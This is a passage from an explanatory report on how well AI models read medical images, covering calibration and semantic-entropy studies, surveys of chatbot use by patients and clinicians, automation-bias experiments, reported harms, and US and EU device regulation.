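If a model is consistently too confident, a simple correction can lower its confidence without changing its answers. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by one number, which researchers choose using cases with known answers. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such corrections still work on images from other sources. It ran more than 1,638 experiments on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, using eight models related to CLIP, a network that matches an image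 to the best-fitting text label. These models do not write answers as chatbots do, so their ECE values are not comparable to those for stated confidence.

Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven approaches by expected calibration error on one dataset, then again on datasets from other sources. Across 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06. Seventeen correlations were negative, and none of the 13 positive ones was statistically significant. With seven approaches per comparison, only very close agreement could have been significant, but the near-zero average still means that an approach's rank on one dataset did little to predict its rank on another. Calibration also usually got worse on the new data. A hospital would therefore need to check calibration on its own images, and again after its scanners or patient population change.

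*MVC-Bench* found no general trade-off between accuracy and calibration. PromptSRC, one method of training a model to grade diabetic eye disease, reached about 72% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.115. Three other methods reached broadly similar accuracy with an ECE of 0.035 to 0.048.

Models that had learned from medical images were usually better calibrated than general ones, although MedCLIP was poorly calibrated on X-rays. The evidence from language models is less favourable to medical training. On the Spanish exam, MedGemma-27B had an ECE 0.026 lower than Gemma-3-27B, the general-purpose model it was built on, but its AUROC was almost the same and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Medical training had made it less confident overall, but its confidence was no better for telling right answers from wrong ones. On brain MRI, MedGemma-4B had a slightly lower ECE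 than Gemma-3-4B but was more confident when wrong.

Developers can also reward a model during training for stating its confidence accurately. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn that this can push stated confidence towards 0% or 100% and interfere with learning to answer. Their method, DualRead, leaves the trained model unchanged and estimates confidence from the model's internal vectors. A small network uses the vector just before the answer begins to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. Once the answer is complete, a second part uses the vectors to assess whether the image supports it. In tests on two small open models, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma 1.5-4B, the combined estimate separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did.

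Xie and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on the image. They replaced each image with a real one for which the same question had a different correct answer. Unlike in Zafar and colleagues' look-alike test, this swap always changes the correct answer. They then selected the cases in which the model went from right to wrong, where a confidence score that depends on the image should fall. Both DualRead and temperature scaling need access to a model's internal values or scores, so a hospital that can see only a closed model's written answers needs another method.

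### Asking the same question repeatedly

A vision-language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same image and question can produce different diagnoses. Gemini 3 Pro's three runs on the first version of RadLE scored within four points of one another, which Datta and colleagues describe as stable. But similar totals are weak evidence that individual patients received the same diagnosis each time. If each diagnosis had a 50% chance of being correct, the total would typically vary by about 3.5 points either side of its average. The model could therefore have changed its diagnosis on many cases and still produced these three scores. To measure repeatability, researchers need to count the cases in which the model gives the same diagnosis every time.

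Discrete semantic entropy turns this variation into a measure of uncertainty. Software asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers are scattered:

entropy = −(sum over groups of *p* × log *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group. Suppose a model reads the smoker's X-ray ten times and answers "cancer" six times, "tuberculosis" three times and "scar" once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

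−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, and ten different ones have the maximum of 2.30 nats. If the entropy is above a chosen cut-off, the software withholds the answer and refers the question to a person.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The test used 706 questions, 500 from a public benchmark and 206 based on clinical images. Each model answered every question 15 times at a setting that makes its wording more random, and once at a less random setting for scoring. The same model then judged whether each pair of the 15 answers meant the same thing. The researchers treat the filter as a way to detect hallucinations, but they measured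 whether the answers were right, so their results cover every kind of error.

They used base-10 logarithms and entropy cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3, about a half and a quarter of the maximum for 15 answers. The example above has an entropy of 0.39 on that scale, so its answer would be given with the 0.6 cut-off but withheld with the 0.3 cut-off.

| Model | Cut-off | Questions answered | Accuracy on those questions |
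|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 706 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 706 | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% |

The paper gives combined accuracies of 62.9% for GPT-4o at 0.6 and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at 0.3. Both appear to be misprints, because its results for the two sets of questions and the gains it reports imply the 65.9% and 68.3% shown here.

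At the stricter cut-off, the filter excluded 372 questions for GPT-4o. The model would have answered about 262 of them wrongly and 110 correctly, so the filter mostly removed errors but also discarded nearly a third of the model's correct answers. About 79 wrong answers still passed the filter.

Part of the gain came from dropping the harder kinds of question. At the stricter cut-off, GPT-4o answered 114 of the 125 benchmark questions about the type of scan, but only 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. On the clinical images, filtering raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34.5% to 45.2%, so more than half of the remaining diagnoses were wrong.

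The stricter cut-off also permits substantial disagreement. If a model calls a head CT normal in nine of 15 answers and reports bleeding in the other six, the entropy is 0.29 and the software still gives an answer. Wienholt and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off separately for each model and use. They estimate that the method costs about $0.72 a question with GPT-4o, mostly for comparing the answers in pairs, and takes about six seconds if the requests run in parallel.

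The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, because it measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are true. If a model's visual features make the smoker's nodule look like a scar, all ten answers may be "scar", and the diagnosis then passes with an entropy of zero. Asking again adds no visual information because the image is the same, and a strong language prior pushes every answer in the same direction. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o consistently but wrongly gave "Noncontrast MRI" as the type of scan, with an entropy of zero.

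Such errors were common on questions about abnormalities, which matter most to a patient. GPT-4.1 answered 31 of these 125 questions consistently enough to pass the stricter cut-off, but only three of those answers were right.

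## Surveys and studies of use by clinicians and patients

A wrong reading of an image does harm only if someone acts on it. The risk therefore depends on how many people ask chatbots to read images, and on whether someone trained to spot the error sees the image before the patient or doctor decides what to do.

### Use by patients

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care every day. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about health care each week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. The company drew on anonymised conversations and a user survey, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). These totals include questions about medical bills and insurance, so they are a poor guide to how many people upload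 scans.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, which found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, 22% wanted to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20% wanted help with lab results. None of the eight reasons mentioned images. Use fell from 44% among adults under 30 to 17% among those aged 65 and over, who are more likely to have had scans.

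The health research organisation KFF polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, and 32% said they used AI for health information, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. Of those users, 41%, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. If respondents counted X-rays and scans as test results, at most 13% of adults had uploaded an image.

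A survey by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, found that 11% of consumers had uploaded prescription information, medical histories, or X-ray and skin images to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers turn to ChatGPT for health advice, but trust remains nascent*. Tebra combined these categories, so the share who had uploaded an image could be far smaller.

Some patients upload images to get a second opinion, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Becker's Hospital Review. The Becker's article, *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey*, also reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. A patient who gets a wrong answer at night can still ask a doctor the next day, but some recent users told Gallup that they had skipped a visit because of advice from AI.

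Patients' satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. In the Pew survey, 95% of those who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. But most patients would probably find a fluent report that their chest X-ray was normal helpful, whether or not it was true.

### What the developers say

OpenAI and Anthropic say that their chatbots do not replace doctors, and they warn in their technical documents against relying on the models to read CT scans. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* that Claude is "not designed or marketed for making clinical diagnoses" and should help people prepare to talk to their doctors.

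OpenAI tightened its usage policies on medical advice in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson said at the time that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand health information. Two months later the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and data from wearable devices. Goldman (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* that some people already upload medical scans to ChatGPT.

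The companies' position makes the most sense when a patient asks a chatbot to explain a radiologist's report, and less when the patient uploads the X-ray itself and the model replies with a diagnosis.

### Use by clinicians

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, more than 81% of physicians used AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. They used it mainly for text. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* lists summarising research and writing clinical documentation as the most common uses.

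An international survey of rheumatologists, *Artificial intelligence in rheumatology and paediatric rheumatology*, shows a similar pattern. Of roughly 460 respondents, 385 had used language models, most often to correct text, but only 45 (9.8%) had used AI to help with a diagnosis. That figure does not separate images from text, so the share who had shown an image to a chatbot may be lower.

In the American Medical Association's survey, 46% of physicians said they would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret radiology results without a physician, and 49% said the same of pathology results. "Results" could mean the written report as well as the image, and the risks differ because a model that explains a report starts from findings a radiologist has made.

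### A survey of experience with hallucinations

The most quoted figures on clinicians' experience come from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. Kim and colleagues describe their sample as 70 clinicians in 15 specialties. They report that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations, including errors in text, and that 84.7% thought these could harm patients.

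The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gives details that weaken both figures. The survey ran online from September to December 2024. Of the 75 people who took part, 70 completed it. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians. Another 29 were medical researchers, 15 were data scientists, and the rest were mostly biomedical engineers.

Neither 91.8% nor 84.7% can be a share of 70 people, because no whole number out of 70 gives either figure. The first matches 56 of 61, and 61 people answered a related question about how often AI answers were correct. Elsewhere the paper reports that 37 people, about half the sample, had encountered hallucinations. The question used a five-point scale from "never" to "frequently", so the two counts may reflect different cut-offs.

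The 84.7% figure for harm is more doubtful. Among samples of 70 or fewer, only 50 out of 59 rounds to that percentage. Fifty-nine people rated how much hallucinations affected their own work, and 50 of them reported at least a low impact. The figure may therefore measure effects on work, which the paper's summary would then be presenting as a judgment about patient safety. It could also come from a separate question about whether a hallucination could change a patient's care or outcome. When asked about effects on patients' health, 21 people saw an effect, 15 did not and 22 were unsure.

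Someone who has been misled by a chatbot has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about hallucinations, so the survey cannot show what share of clinicians have encountered them. Its list of tasks also had no entry for reading images. Respondents most often reported hallucinations in literature reviews (38 mentions), compared with 15 for diagnosing patients. The survey does establish that people in medical work were encountering these errors in late 2024 and that many knew to check, since 51 had compared an answer with another source.

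### Experiments with wrong AI findings

Checking is harder when the error concerns an image and the reader has to decide quickly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they showed a rating that they had chosen themselves but attributed to a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

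In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries twice, once without AI and once with marks from software that looks for aneurysms (bulges in a weakened artery). Some marks were false alarms on harmless variations, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. The table shows how often readers correctly rated those scans as unremarkable, alongside the mammogram results.

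| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The false marks did not sway the very experienced readers of brain scans, but the very experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, so that study is too small to show that experience fully protects readers.

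The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they compare them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestion. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have raised their score by about 15 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 45. The brain scan study has the better comparison, and its inexperienced readers lost 40 points.

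Studies of other kinds of images have found similar results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to make errors on hard cases.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists may be more easily influenced than they report. Their answers could also be accurate, since a radiologist who sees the software's answer first may never form a separate impression for it to conflict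 with. Reading the image before looking at the AI's answer would then be a simple safeguard.

Neither experiment tested a general-purpose model. The mammogram ratings were simulated, and the aneurysm software does one task. General-purpose models are wrong more often on difficult images than the simulated ratings were. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 ratings wrong, while even Gemini 3 Pro failed about half of the RadLE cases. Clinicians might become suspicious of a model that is often wrong, but only if they find out about the errors.

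General-purpose models also explain their diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but the studies it covers did not test this directly. An explanation could also help clinicians catch an error, but only if they check the findings it describes against the image. Researchers could measure the effect by giving radiologists the same wrong diagnosis with and without a paragraph of supporting findings, and counting how many accept it in each case.

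Patients cannot make this check, and they often reach the wrong diagnosis with a chatbot's help even when no images are involved. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 and cited by *Scientific American*, people who used language models to diagnose a hypothetical condition reached the right conclusion only about a third of the time.

### Reported harms and successes

The published accounts of serious harm mostly concern advice about symptoms and treatment. Scientific American reports that a 75-year-old man in Seattle died of a treatable leukaemia after refusing treatment. He had reportedly relied on AI-generated material that wrongly suggested he had a rare complication. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking care for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism).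 OpenAI replied that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The first case is a press account and the second is an untested legal claim, and neither establishes what would have happened without the chatbot.

A less serious problem is lost appointment time. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that he can spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice.

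The evidence for successes is no stronger. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* mentions Alex, a four-year-old for whom a language model suggested a diagnosis that doctors had missed, and warns that hallucinations may mislead many more patients. In a survey by a commercial website, *1 in 3 Americans Say AI Diagnosed a Health Problem*, 17.4% of US adults said that they had used AI to correct their doctor and that the doctor had agreed. These are patients' own accounts and cover every kind of medical question.

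Judith Miller, a 77-year-old from Wisconsin, asked Claude to explain the results of an imaging study, and it gave several possible interpretations. She told Scientific American that this helped her participate more fully in the follow-up appointment, and that she did not regard Claude as "a source of absolute truth". Her doctor still made the decisions, so a mistake by Claude would probably have been noticed.

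Individual cases like these cannot show whether chatbots' readings of images do more good than harm. Patients who catch a doctor's mistake with a chatbot's help can report it, but a smoker whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a lung nodule may not learn of the error for a year, and even then may not connect the late diagnosis with the chatbot. Hospitals could better estimate the harm by asking patients with delayed diagnoses whether they had consulted a chatbot.

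### Regulation in the United States and the European Union

US law treats software that analyses medical images more strictly than software that works with text. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

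Under the FDA's revised guidance, a language model that turns a radiologist's written findings, such as a 15-millimetre nodule with an irregular edge in a smoker, into a draft summary and a suggested diagnosis may now qualify for "enforcement discretion" if a clinician reviews the result. This means that the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules. Software that examines the X-ray itself does not qualify, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, likewise expects little change for conventional radiology AI.

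A general-purpose chatbot can analyse an image and advise a patient in one conversation. Each function appears to make a chatbot that diagnoses a patient's X-ray a medical device. Decision support for patients is generally a device, according to a summary by the training organisation CITI Program.

The developers' best argument for staying outside these rules is that the exemption depends on a product's intended use, and they say their chatbots are not intended for diagnosis. The argument against them is that they know patients upload scans, and that at least one of them now sells a product built around personal health data. Winters's lawsuit makes the related claim that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. The FDA has asked for public comment on generative AI, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, so its position may change.

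Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. The regulation covers software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosis, as shown by the label, instructions and promotional material. A disclaimer therefore counts in a developer's favour in Europe too, but advertising that says a chatbot can read scans would count against the developer.
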